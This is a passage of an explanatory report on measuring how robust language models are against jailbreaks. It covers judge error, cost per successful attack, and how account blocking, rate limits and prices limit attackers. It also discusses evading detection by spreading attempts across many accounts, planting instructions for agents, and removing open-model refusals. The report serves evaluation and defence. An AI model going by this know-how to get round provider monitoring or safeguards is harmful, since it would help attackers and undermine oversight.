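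Simple filters can reduce that number. Hughes and colleagues ignored responses of 50 words or fewer and those that differed from the request by eight words or fewer, because their judge often wrongly flagged short answers and restatements of the request. However, these filters also exclude short answers that are harmful.

Reviewers' mistakes also accumulate. A reviewer who wrongly accepts 5% of false successes has a 40% chance of accepting at least one out of ten. A second opinion is most valuable for requests that count as broken because of a single response. Reviewers who see only flagged responses also can't find the successes the judge missed, so the tester should have people label a random sample of the unflagged responses.

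If checking everything is too expensive, the tester can correct the total. Solving the identity for α gives

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form. For the two systems that scored 46% and 60%, the estimates are (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60, both 50%. The tester has to estimate TPR and FPR from human-labelled responses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and a way to choose which responses to label so that the interval is narrower.

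*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out two limits. First, when TPR and FPR are close, the formula divides by a small number, so small errors in the inputs become large errors in the answer. Second, using error rates measured on one model to correct another model's score assumes that the judge errs equally often on both. The case of the two equally safe systems shows what happens when that assumption is false.

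The first limit is severe for any-success rates. In an example where the measured ASR@100 is 70% and the judge never misses a broken request, the relevant FPR is now the share of unbroken requests for which the judge reports at least one false success in 100 attempts.

| Judge's f per attempt | Unbroken requests falsely counted | Corrected ASR@100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 55% | 33% |
| 1.0% | 63% | 18% |
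| 1.2% | 70% | about 0 |

Very few validation sets could distinguish an f of 0.8% from one of 1.2%. Even a judge that makes no mistakes on 100 failed attempts could have an f of 3%, by the rule of three. To be 95% confident that the false ASR@100 is below 5%, a tester would need about 5,800 failed attempts with no false positives. For large k, it is therefore better to check the successes than to correct the total. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends validating the whole procedure, including how it selects and combines responses, and not just the judge's verdicts on single responses.

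A better definition of success prevents some errors from arising at all. Keyword matching asks only whether the model refused, but an attacker wants a useful answer. Under the StrongREJECT criteria, the judge rates a response from 1 to 5 for specificity (s) and for how convincing it is (c). A refusal scores 0, and any other response scores

(s + c − 2)/8.

A response with s = 3 and c = 5 scores 0.75, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* counted anything above 0.5 as a success. A response that only translates the request back into English scores 0, because any response without specific, helpful information counts as a refusal under the criteria. Mu found that methods that break the judgement into parts in this way, such as StrongREJECT and JADES, matched human judgements more often than methods that use a model's single overall verdict.

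Usefulness is harder to judge than refusal. A language model may rate instructions as specific and convincing when they are wrong, and checking them can take an expert. The human labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* assessed whether the model had complied, not whether its answer was useful, so they counted malicious code as harmful even if it wouldn't run. That definition is sensible for a study of refusals, but it overstates how much help an attacker would get. With harassment or a threatening letter, though, the text itself is harmful, and there may be no technical accuracy to check.

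Stricter criteria usually miss more real successes, so the best balance depends on k, the number of attempts. In a single-attempt test, a judge that misses a quarter of successes understates the rate by a quarter. For ASR@1,000, the same judge has about the same effect as making 750 attempts instead of 1,000, which is worth accepting for a much lower false-positive rate f. This doesn't hold if the judge always misses a certain kind of answer, such as one in code or in another language, because it will still miss those answers however many attempts are made.

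## Should robustness be stated as the cost of a success?

An any-success rate doesn't show how much effort each success took. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) gives the example of two models asked to write a defamatory article. One complies on the first attempt, and the other first complies on the tenth. Over ten attempts both score 100%, though the second took ten times the effort.

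Security engineers often describe a system's strength by its work factor, the computational effort an attacker needs to break it. Ehghaghi and colleagues want to judge language models in a similar way. Unlike the any-success rate, the average cost of a success on a given request doesn't rise just because the tester allows more attempts. Testers can also compare this cost with what the answer is worth to an attacker. On this view, a developer can deter many attackers by making success expensive, even if it remains possible.

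### From a probability to a price

For a request with constant p and independent attempts, let M be the average number of attempts up to and including the first success. The attacker always makes one attempt. With probability 1 − p it fails, and the attacker is back at the start with M more attempts to make on average. So

M = 1 + (1 − p)·M, which gives M = 1/p.

If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the average cost of a success is c/p. At one cent per attempt and p = 1%, a success costs $1 on average. That would deter a spammer who expects to earn 50 cents from it, but not a thief who expects to earn $100.

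Individual attackers can pay much more than the average. At p = 1%, about 13% of them need more than 200 attempts.

The judge's false positives limit the highest number of attempts per success that the test can measure. If the judge wrongly marks 1% of responses as harmful, a model that never complies will seem to give one harmful answer per 100 attempts on average.

### Three averages for ten requests

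A problem arises when a tester combines requests. Suppose nine requests have p = 0.5 and one has p = 0.001. Each easy request takes 2 attempts on average to succeed, and the hard one takes 1,000.

| Way of averaging | Attempts per success |
|---|---|
| Mean over the ten requests | 101.8 |
| Median request | 2 |
| Total attempts over total successes, with equal attempts at each request | 2.2 |

The first figure, (9 × 2 + 1,000)/10, is the right one for an attacker who needs an answer to a particular request and doesn't know in advance whether it is easy. The third is 10/4.501, because one attempt at each of the ten requests yields 4.501 successes on average. It suits an attacker who picks a new request at random for each attempt and will accept an answer to any of them.

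Even "total attempts over total successes" is ambiguous, because the result depends on when the tester stops. If the tester keeps trying each request until it succeeds, the ten successes take 1,018 attempts on average and the ratio becomes 101.8. A published figure for attempts per success therefore needs to include the stopping rule.

The mean of 1/p across requests is never smaller than 1 divided by the mean of p, and the gap grows as p varies more between requests. This is because lowering p from 2% to 1% adds 50 attempts to the average number needed for a success, while raising it from 2% to 3% removes only about 17.

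### When the average is infinite

With the Beta distribution used earlier for forecasting, the mean cost can be infinite even though every request would succeed eventually. The density of p is p^(α−1)·(1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β). To find the mean of 1/p, multiply this density by 1/p and take the area under the curve. Dividing by p lowers the first exponent by one, so the area is

B(α − 1, β) / B(α, β).

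Since B(x, y) = Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x + y), this equals Γ(α − 1)/Γ(α) multiplied by Γ(α + β)/Γ(α + β − 1). The gamma function has the property that Γ(x) = (x − 1)·Γ(x − 1), so the first ratio is 1/(α − 1) and the second is α + β − 1. For α above 1, therefore,

mean of 1/p = (α + β − 1)/(α − 1).

The area is infinite when α is 1 or less. Near p = 0 the curve behaves like p^(α−2). The area under p^(α−2) from a small ε to 1 is ln(1/ε) when α = 1 and (ε^(α−1) − 1)/(1 − α) when α is smaller. Both grow without limit as ε approaches 0.

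The three sets of requests below all have an average p of 10%, so a single-attempt test could not tell them apart.

| Distribution of p | Attempts for ASR of 50% | Attempts for ASR of 90% | Mean attempts per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 2, β = 18 | 8 | 40 | 19 |
| α = 1.1, β = 9.9 | 9 | 71 | 100 |
| α = 0.4, β = 3.6 | 16 | about 1,040 | infinite |

This matters in practice because α is often well below 1 in fits to real attacks, as in the forecasts by Feng and colleagues. The average measured in any test is finite, but it depends mostly on the few hardest requests and tends to keep rising as the tester adds requests.

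The result also depends on the assumed shape of the distribution of p. Under Biroli's log-normal model, the mean number of attempts is finite. If the median p is 1% and one standard deviation is a factor of ten, the mean is about 1,400 attempts, 14 times the number for the median request. So whether the mean is finite depends on how many requests have a p very close to zero, which a test can't observe.

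Medians and other quantiles avoid the problem. A tester can report how many attempts it takes for half of the requests to succeed, and how many for 90%, provided the test runs long enough to reach those levels. If it doesn't, the tester can report only that the figure is higher than the number of attempts made.

Another solution is a capped mean, which counts a request that never succeeds within k attempts as having used k. Attempt j takes place only if the first j − 1 have failed, which has probability (1 − p)^(j−1). Adding these up from j = 1 to k gives

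capped mean = (1 − (1 − p)^k)/p

for a single request. For the ten requests above, the capped mean is 11.3 attempts at a cap of 100 and 65.0 at a cap of 1,000. It is always finite, but a reader needs to know the cap, and also the ASR, because a request that nearly succeeded by attempt 100 and one that never would both count as 100.

The cap can be set at the point where an attacker would give up. An attacker who doesn't know p will take each failure as a sign that p is low, and eventually stop. Suppose the attacker knows that p varies as in the last row of the table. After k failures, the best estimate of p for the request is 0.4/(4 + k). At one cent per attempt, an answer worth $1 justifies another attempt only while that estimate is above 1%, so the attacker gives up after 36 failures. If the answer is worth $10, the attacker gives up after 396. Because the attacker stops in both cases,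 the infinite mean applies to neither.

### Counting calls to the target

The simplest unit of cost is a call to the target model. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, favour it because every attack on a hosted model must make these calls, providers limit them, and testers can count them exactly. Their comparison, published in August 2026, tested 11 attacks on five models and allowed up to 100 calls per request, including calls that were refused or blocked.

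Two of the attacks changed places as the budget grew. In one, a second language model searches for better prompts, and the other makes random edits to characters. On Llama 3.1 8B, with 200 requests from HarmBench, the results were:

| Attack | ASR@5 | ASR@100 | Capped mean (100 calls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search by a second model | 60.5% | 91.5% | 16.2 |
| Random character edits | 43.5% | 96.0% | 27.4 |

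An attacker who can make only five calls should use the search. With 100 calls, random edits break slightly more requests but use more calls. The search scores better on the capped mean because that measure gives credit for early success. The capped mean and ASR@100 can therefore rank the attacks differently without either being wrong.

The 4.5-point lead at 100 calls is nine requests out of 200, so it is much less certain than the 17-point gap at five calls. The same reversal appeared in an average over all five models on another set of requests, where the search led 36.4% to 27.2% at five calls and trailed 71.6% to 78.6% at 100. It did not happen against GPT-4o on the HarmBench requests, where the search still led 85.0% to 54.5% at 100 calls.

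To check whether a few requests were driving these patterns, He and colleagues redrew the set of requests at random 2,000 times for two of the models and recalculated the curves. The broad patterns held, but some attacks were too close to rank at particular budgets. This check doesn't measure how much the results would vary if the attacks were run again.

An attack that uses a second model has costs beyond its calls to the target. On Llama 3.1 8B, one attack succeeded on 60% of a set of requests with a single call to the target per request, but made an average of 17.5 calls to the attacker's own model. Another needed a budget of 13 target calls per request to reach the same level, but averaged only 7.1 calls to the attacker's model. Which attack is preferable depends on the price of each kind of call and on how much the attacker minds being noticed. He et al. report the two counts separately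 and acknowledge that neither includes the length of the texts, the prices charged for them or the human work of writing templates.

### Counting computation

*Risk Under Pressure* (June 2026) measures every part of an attack on one scale, the number of arithmetic operations. A model with N parameters needs about 2NL operations to process L tokens. For each step of an attack, Ehghaghi and colleagues add up the operations for the target's response, any second model, any search that uses the target's internal calculations, and the judge. They ran three attacks on ten small open models for up to ten steps per request. Their main measure is the average computation used per request by the step at which half of the requests have succeeded.

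The attacks differ enormously on this scale. The table compares a search that uses the model's internal calculations with a set of fixed templates, on two sizes of Qwen 2.5:

| | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Search: trillions of operations to reach 50% | 20.0 | 399.7 |
| Search: ASR after ten steps | 99% | 73% |
| Templates: trillions of operations to reach 50% | 8.2 | 22.8 |
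| Templates: ASR after ten steps | 99% | 94% |

On the larger model, the search costs about 18 times as much as the templates and succeeds less often. An attacker would have no reason to use it there, so a developer who tested only the search would overestimate the cost of a success.

Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that the larger model gives strong protection against the search, which needed twenty times as much computation as it did on the smaller model. But much of that increase comes from the larger model's size. It is about 15 times as large, so each step of the search takes roughly 15 times the computation even if the model is no better at refusing. The fall in ASR from 99% to 73% is clearer evidence of a real improvement.

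If an attack has not reached a 50% success rate after ten steps, the paper records its cost as infinite. One version of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, was assigned an infinite cost for two attacks that had reached 31% and 42%. Both might have passed 50% with more steps, so the results give only a lower limit on the cost, as with any censored request.

The amount of computation doesn't change with the hardware or the price of electricity, but it is a poor measure for hosted models. He and colleagues object that outsiders can't count the operations inside a closed system, and that a single total doesn't show how often the attack contacts the target. An attacker also pays the provider's price for each call, whatever the provider spends on computing.

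### Dollars for a universal jailbreak

The *AI Security Leaderboard*, run by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, states robustness in dollars. It also measures the cost of a bigger success, finding a universal jailbreak, which it defines as a technique that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. In June and July 2026, its testers built 1,000 random combinations of 67 known jailbreak components and tried them on leading commercial models.

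The most detailed estimate imagines an attacker who works through these combinations in random order. The attacker first tries each one on eight requests and drops it if fewer than four succeed. Any survivor goes on to a total of 103 requests, enough to distinguish a technique that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time with reasonable confidence. The attacker stops at the first combination to pass. The average cost is

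c × (8 + 95s) × (1/w) × r,

where c is the price of an attempt, s is the share of combinations that survive the first test, w is the share that pass both, and r is a correction for near-duplicates. If c is 5 cents, s is 5%, w is 1% and r is 1, the attacker makes 12.75 attempts per combination and tries 100 combinations, for a cost of about $64. Without the first test, the same search would cost about $515.

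The correction r raises the calculated cost when the successful combinations share most of their components, because it treats ten versions of one idea as one weakness. But an attacker who draws combinations at random needs 1/w draws on average, however similar the successful ones are. With r included, the result is closer to an index of robustness than to the attacker's expected cost.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
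|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 combinations | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost of finding one in any domain | $58 | $278 | none found | none found |
| Cost by domain, with the first test | $102–206 | $307–581 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Cost by domain, without the first test | $719–954 | $1,900–6,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The ranges leave out biology, where the search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models.

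The price depends heavily on the definition. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, says that an attacker could break Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain for $24. This figure is the total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found, so it is another case of total attempts over total successes. The two versions of the longer calculation give $206 and $954 for the same model and domain. The ranking of the models is much more stable than the prices, and it stayed the same when the testers varied the size of the first test, the 75% threshold and the other settings.

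The $14,200 figure for the two strongest models comes from applying the rule of three to the share of combinations that would pass. It is a lower limit only on the average cost of this search, and about 63% of attackers who search at random pay less than the average. The limit also does not cover attacks outside the pool, and the testers left out all methods that adapt to the target's responses.

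Grading errors probably make the prices too high. A response counted as a success only if all three automated evaluators accepted it. Compared with human labels on 600 responses, their combined verdict wrongly accepted 2.3% of failures and missed 23.6% of successes. If those rates applied evenly, a technique would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the 75% threshold. In biology the evaluators missed 33% of successes, so a technique that always worked would score about 67% and fall short.

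The absence of universal jailbreaks in biology is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The misses can't be perfectly even, because the earlier Grok 4.3 had ten universal jailbreaks in biology when an expert chose the combinations. The miss rate for the strongest providers is unknown, because the human labellers found no successes among the 200 responses, out of 600, that came from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

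### Combining cost and success in one score

*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, August 2026), a paper about defending models in long conversations, combines effort and success into a single number. It divides the average effort per request by the attack success rate, then divides the result by the same figure for the undefended model. A score of 5 means that each success takes five times as much effort as it would without the defense.

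For a single request with constant p, the capped mean is (1 − (1 − p)^k)/p and the any-success rate is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so their ratio is exactly 1/p whatever the cap. For a mixed set of requests, the ratio is the average number of attempts per success for an attacker who gives up on a request after k failures and moves on to another. With the ten requests used earlier, this attacker needs 2.7 attempts per success with a cap of 6 and 12.4 with a cap of 100, because with the higher cap the attacker makes more failed attempts on the hard request.

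The final score becomes unreliable when successes are rare. Across seven attacks, the defended model scored between 3.1 and 122. The highest score comes from an attack that succeeded on two of 120 requests (1.7%), with at most six attempts at each request. One more success would have lowered the score to about 81, and one fewer would have raised it to about 244. At 95% confidence, two successes in 120 are compatible with a true rate from 0.2% to 5.9%, so the score could be from about 35 to 1,000.

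Miah and colleagues also measure effort differently for different attacks, counting turns of conversation for some and whole attempts or rounds of search for others. Dividing by the effort needed against the undefended model cancels the unit, so the score can fairly compare two defences against the same attack. But it leaves out the absolute effort, and a tenfold increase matters much less if a success originally took one attempt than if it took a thousand.

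A score from October 2026 keeps the success rate and takes off points for effort. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, give a failure 0 and a success

1 − 0.2·(K/N)²,

where K is the number of steps after the first and N is the most that the attack may use. They chose the constant 0.2 themselves. It keeps every success between 0.8 and 1, so an attack that always uses its full allowance and succeeds on 60% of requests scores 48%, still ahead of one that succeeds on 47% at the first attempt.

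Because N is the attack's own limit, the same number of extra steps can also incur different penalties. A success after 20 extra steps loses 0.2 if the limit is 20, but only about 0.001 if the limit is 250. For one of the three attacks tested, the scores on three models were 13.6%, 24.8% and 48%, which are 0.8 times its success rates of 17%, 31% and 60%. Every success had received the maximum penalty, so the new score added no information to the success rate.

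Menon and Cheng justify the penalty by saying that each call gives the provider another chance to notice the attack. If so, the penalty should be calculated from the probability of being noticed. With a 1% chance per call, an attacker would get through 250 extra calls unnoticed only 8% of the time, so a success at that point should score about 0.08. Their advice to publish the ordinary success rate next to the new score is sound, because it at least lets readers see how much the penalty lowered the score.

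### Objections to a price

The cost of a successful jailbreak depends on the attack as well as the model, and it falls when someone finds a better attack. In the *AI Security Leaderboard* tests, an experienced tester put together 500 combinations by hand. Of these, 385 (77%) were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 231 (46%) for Gemini 3.1 Pro, up from 6.3% and 1.8%. An attacker with the same knowledge would therefore have to try about 12 times fewer combinations for Grok and 26 times fewer for Gemini. Paying for the expert's time would offset some of that saving, and the amount of time needed can change quickly. According to Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. Once someone publishes a working jailbreak, other attackers can use it without searching for their own.

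Success rates have the same weakness, since an ASR measured with last year's attacks is just as out of date. Testers should therefore report each cost with its date and the attack used. Barring errors by the judge, the lowest cost of a success that a tester finds is an upper limit on the cost to the best-informed attacker. That limit can only fall as attacks improve, unless the developer changes the model.

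Token prices also change over time and differ between providers. If a provider doubles its prices, c/p doubles even if the model refuses no more often than before. Publishing the number of attempts and tokens alongside the dollar cost mostly solves this, because readers can recalculate the cost at current prices and compare models at equal prices.

Making one model more expensive to jailbreak may also achieve little if others stay cheap. An attacker who can use information from any model will choose the one that costs least to jailbreak, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that the weakest models largely determine everyone's security. A developer can reply that the cost of jailbreaking its own model still shows whether its safeguards work, and that cost matters more if the model can do something harmful that models that are cheaper to jailbreak can't.

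The most serious objection is that an average cost counts every success equally. A cost of $1 per answer could be for an insult or for help with a nerve agent. Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They found that, for one safety-trained model, the computation needed to reach a 50% success rate varied about fivefold between categories of harm. Reporting a separate cost for each category is better than reporting one average, though each estimate is then based on fewer requests.

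Even a price for a single category supports only some conclusions about deterrence. A fraudster who earns $20 from each victim will probably stop when an answer costs $50. Someone planning a mass killing isn't comparing costs with earnings, and the harm to others could be millions of times greater than anything the attacker pays. A high price helps against that person only if they can't afford it or if getting the answer takes so long that somebody notices.

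## How many attempts can a real attacker make?

A success rate over 1,000 attempts matters only if an attacker can make 1,000 attempts. Some can make far more, while others will give up or lose their account after ten.

### One person with one account

A casual user makes only as many attempts as their patience allows. Someone who asks once, rewords the request twice and gives up has made three attempts, which at p = 1% gives about a 3% chance of an answer. The provider still has to consider the total number of answers across all such users, which it can predict from the per-attempt rate.

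A persistent person who makes one attempt every 30 seconds can make 120 in an hour, and at p = 1% the chance of at least one success is 70%. Price hardly matters, because a subscription costs the same for ten messages as for several hundred. OpenAI's price list for enterprise customers lists five-hour and weekly limits on the usage included in a plan, so an attacker may have to spread a long series of attempts over several days.

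The provider may also notice repeated attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists them among the threats to its cybersecurity safeguards. For biology and chemistry, the company relies on "refusals, blocks, and bans" to slow attackers down.

### The chance of success before a block

A small model shows how much blocking could matter. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, each failure leads to a block with probability q, and the attacker continues until one or the other happens. Let S be the chance that success comes first. The first attempt succeeds with probability p. With probability (1 − p)(1 − q) it fails without a block, and the attacker is back at the start. So

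S = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)·S, which gives S = p/(p + q − pq).

With p = 1% and q = 5%, S is about 17%, whereas success would be certain if q were 0. The attacker makes about 17 attempts on average before the series ends.

| Chance of success before a block | q = 0.1% | q = 1% | q = 5% | q = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1% | 50% | 9.1% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| p = 1% | 91% | 50% | 17% | 2.0% |
| p = 10% | 99% | 92% | 69% | 18% |

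When p and q are both small, only their ratio matters. Either halving p or doubling q would cut the 17% to about 9%. A provider that can't make its model refuse more reliably can therefore get the same protection by catching more of the failed attempts.

Catching more failed attempts would also block more legitimate users, because they get refusals too. If 5% of refusals led to a block, a security researcher whose ordinary work triggered 20 refusals would have a 64% chance of losing their account. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that account-level enforcement is coarse and that its automated systems may flag some valuable defensive work.

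As with ASR@k, the average p isn't enough to calculate S for a set of requests. Models A and B from the earlier comparison both had a per-attempt rate of 2%, spread evenly over 100 requests for A and concentrated on two for B. With q = 5%, an attacker succeeds before being blocked on 29% of requests to A and 2% of requests to B. A's ASR@100 of 87% therefore greatly overstates what one account could achieve. Blocking makes no difference for B, because the two weak requests succeed on the first attempt.

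Refusal rates in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) illustrate the limits of blocking when p is high. On a set of cyberattack jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If every test prompt had the same chance of working and q were 5%, S would be 93% for Sol and 65% for Astra, although Sol's p is almost five times as high. Both values of S are upper limits for these refusal rates, because S would be lower if some prompts were more likely to work than others.

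A constant q is also too simple. OpenAI describes escalating an account for review once it reaches a risk threshold, which implies that one failure may have no consequence and several may have a large one. Suppose each failure has a 5% chance of raising a flag, and the provider closes the account at the third flag. With p = 1%, the attacker's chance of success is 42%, compared with 17% if the provider closes the account at the first flag.

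p may change as well. OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts that it judges to be higher risk, and its monitoring of high-risk users covers more context. If the provider closes an account at the second flag, the attacker in the example has a 31% chance of success. If the first flag also lowers p from 1% to 0.1%, that chance falls to 18%, so the second flag's worth of attempts is nearly useless to the attacker.

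Delays in review help the attacker. If the attacker makes another 100 attempts during a review, there is a 63% chance that at least one of those 100 succeeds at p = 1%.

### What providers disclose about blocking

To estimate q for a real service, we would need data on accounts that repeatedly sent clearly prohibited requests, including how many the provider blocked and after how many attempts. OpenAI's description of enforcement in the system card has no such figures. It lists the possible responses: extra monitoring, stricter blocking, a prompt to apply for a vetted-access programme, loss of access to advanced biology or cybersecurity capabilities, and suspension or a ban. The thresholds differ between products and change over time. OpenAI says the card summarises an internal report containing details that could help attackers. That is a reasonable ground for secrecy, but it leaves readers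 unable to check how well enforcement works.

Other evidence is also qualitative. The AI Brief's *Our commitment to community safety*, a summary of an OpenAI post, says OpenAI may ban a user's other accounts and try to detect new ones. If that works, the assumption that a block ends the series of attempts is realistic. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for one of the company's most capable models, says that using the model normally requires 30 days of data retention for safety monitoring. Monitoring stored conversations can lead to a block after the model has already answered, in which case the block only prevents later answers.

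SecurityWeek covered Anthropic's response to a researcher who claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5. The company said that another model had produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. It also reviewed recent usage more widely and found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to get dangerous content. This is some evidence that serious jailbreaks are rare, but reviewers can find only the jailbreaks they recognise. The review also doesn't show how many people tried, or how many attempts they made before stopping.

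### An automated attacker with a paid account

A program can make attempts much faster than a person can. Developers usually reach a commercial model through an API, a paid interface for programs. OpenAI's API rates run from $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Luna to $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic charges $8 and $40 for Claude Fable 5.2.

The cost of 10,000 attempts depends on their length as well as the model:

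| Cost of 10,000 attempts | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short: 500 tokens in, 500 out | $7 | $240 | $300 |
| Short, plus 5,000 tokens of reasoning | $67 | $2,240 | $2,800 |
| Long agent task: 200,000 in, 20,000 out | $640 | $24,000 | $30,000 |

Cost alone will therefore stop few people from making thousands of short attempts. A thousand short attempts with GPT-6 Astra cost about $30, and less if most end in a brief refusal. Cost becomes a real limit when each attempt is a long agent task, or when p is extremely small. At p = 1 in a million, short attempts with GPT-6 Astra would cost $30,000 per success on average.

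*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) reports that testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used a program to send thousands of prompts to a system that had refused to help make a lethal mixture. The system eventually gave detailed instructions. The article doesn't name the system, and professional testers may have permissions that ordinary customers lack, so the result doesn't show that a customer could have sent that many prompts.

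For an attacker with an ordinary customer account, detection could matter much more than price. If p is 0.01%, a success with GPT-6 Astra takes 10,000 short attempts on average and costs about $300, which many attackers could afford. But if one in 1,000 failed attempts leads to a block, the attacker has only a 9% chance of succeeding before being blocked.

An attacker may instead be one of many users of another company's product, which sends every user's queries through a single API account. OpenAI lets such companies attach an identifier to each user's traffic, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole product. Without these identifiers, OpenAI has less information to link one person's repeated attempts.

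### Many attackers acting separately

Blocking one person doesn't stop others from trying. If ten people each have a 17% chance of success before being blocked, the chance that at least one succeeds is 84%. On average, 1.7 of the ten get an answer.

Whether the 84% or the 17% matters depends on what the attackers want. If they want dangerous instructions that anyone can copy, one success may be enough for all ten. If each wants a threatening letter to a particular victim, each needs a separate answer.

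Many people trying can make up for a very small p. If 1,000 people each make ten attempts at the same request with p = 0.01%, the chance that at least one of them gets an answer is 63%, even though each person's chance is only 0.1%. A provider watching for long runs of failures would see nothing unusual in any one account. OpenAI says it assesses cybersecurity risk across whole operations and campaigns, partly because a user can combine permissible steps from different sessions and accounts into something harmful.

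### A model on the attacker's own computer

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. A person who runs such a model has no provider to set a rate limit, read the conversations or close an account. Each attempt takes only computing time.

Repeated attempts are often unnecessary in this case. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that basic techniques can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals, and that a user can switch off any separate monitoring. Afterwards p may be close to 1 for every request. An ASR@k measured on the original model is then a poor guide to misuse, because it applies only while the refusals are in place. The developer also can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

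The model's ability is the main remaining limit. The report, which covers models released up to October 2025, put open models four to eight months behind closed ones. According to the report, strong safeguards on the most capable closed models can still give society time to prepare for a dangerous capability before it becomes cheap and widely available. This argument depends on the length of the gap, which the closed model's refusals cannot extend.

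### An instruction planted where an agent will read it

An AI agent may read web pages, emails and files while working for its user, and an attacker can plant an instruction in that material. Each time an agent reads the instruction, the attacker gets one attempt, and the victim pays for the computation.

An agent may read an instruction in a private email only once, so the per-attempt rate is the relevant measure. Different people's agents may read an instruction on a popular web page thousands of times. The attacker is then limited by how many times agents read the text before somebody removes it or a developer changes the agents' defences.

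OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against this kind of attack with an automated attacker. The model resisted on 99.79% of queries, up from 96.23% previously, so p fell about 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. If every planted instruction had the same p, the chance of at least one success in 100 readings would fall from 98% to 19%. Even at the lower p, the chance would reach 88% after 1,000 readings.

These are upper limits, because some planted instructions work much better than others. At an average p of 0.21%, a million readings would produce about 2,100 successes. The real number could be far higher or lower, since the test's attacks aren't a sample of what people plant on real websites.

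### Expert time

Skilled attackers study how the safeguards respond and build a technique that defeats them, rather than simply resending a request. Hours of work may therefore describe their effort better than a count of attempts.

The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. By its demanding standard, such a jailbreak must reliably extract prohibited information that is about as accurate as what a similarly capable model would give without safeguards. The time an expert needed to find one for biological misuse on two leading systems rose about 40-fold in six months, from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours (the rise mentioned in the previous section).

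The rise is evidence of progress, but it doesn't mean that p fell by a factor of 40. The tester used a publicly known weakness on the earlier system but had to develop a new technique for the later one. If somebody had published that technique, the next attacker might have needed only minutes. Each time also comes from a single test, so we don't know how much another expert's time would differ.

Strong protection in one domain may not extend to others. Davies, who leads the testing team, described a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. That 30-fold difference is nearly as large as the improvement over six months. Across recent models from different providers, jailbreak times ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. Davies attributes the stronger defences to targeted investment by companies. Davies also calls time "a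 pretty rough metric".

Testers can have help that an outside attacker would not. In a joint project on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards, versions of models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of its internal monitors. It also switched off some enforcement during testing, whereas an outsider could lose an account partway through. The published 7-hour figure is for an unnamed system, so it is unclear how much inside access that tester had. The institute expects a novice to take far longer. Davies says his team builds more sophisticated attacks each time defences improve, so the 40-fold rise may understate how much stronger the safeguards became.

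Figures from 2026 are harder to compare. In May, The Star reported that the same team had got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. That is close to the earlier time for biology, but hacking is a different domain.

OpenAI hired four outside firms to look for jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra, and none found one that met OpenAI's criteria. A qualifying technique had to unlock prohibited behaviour, and its severity depended on how well the model could still do the relevant work. If each firm's effort counts as one campaign, four failures give a 95% upper limit of 53% on the chance that a fifth campaign would succeed. Each firm probably ran many campaigns, which would strengthen the evidence of robustness, but only against similar methods.

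OpenAI also ran automated searches for jailbreaks. One measured part of this work used an estimated 200,000 hours on A100-class processors, counting only the time spent running the model under attack. The searches found further jailbreaks that got the model to help develop cyberattacks, and OpenAI added defences against them. Calculating the processor time per jailbreak would require knowing how many the searches found. The attacking programs also had access to the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which customers don't have.

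### One search, many answers

A universal jailbreak separates the cost of the search from the cost of using the result. If the search costs F, each attempt afterwards costs c, and the technique works with probability u, then N answers cost

F + N·c/u

on average. Suppose an expert charges $100 an hour and takes 7 hours, an attempt costs 3 cents, and the technique works 90% of the time. Ten answers cost about $70 each. A thousand cost 73 cents each, and 100,000 cost 4 cents each.

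Plain repetition at p = 1% would cost $3 per answer however many answers the attacker wanted. The search is therefore worth paying for only if somebody wants more than about 236 answers. If p is 0.01%, repetition costs $300 per answer and the search pays for itself by the third. (For weaker models a random search for a universal jailbreak can cost less than $100, as the dollar estimates in the previous section showed.)

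A wording that has worked once can be far more likely to work again than a new one, as the earlier experiments with repeated prompts showed, so independent resampling is the wrong model for this attacker. A tester can check how reusable a successful wording is by sending it again and trying it on other requests.

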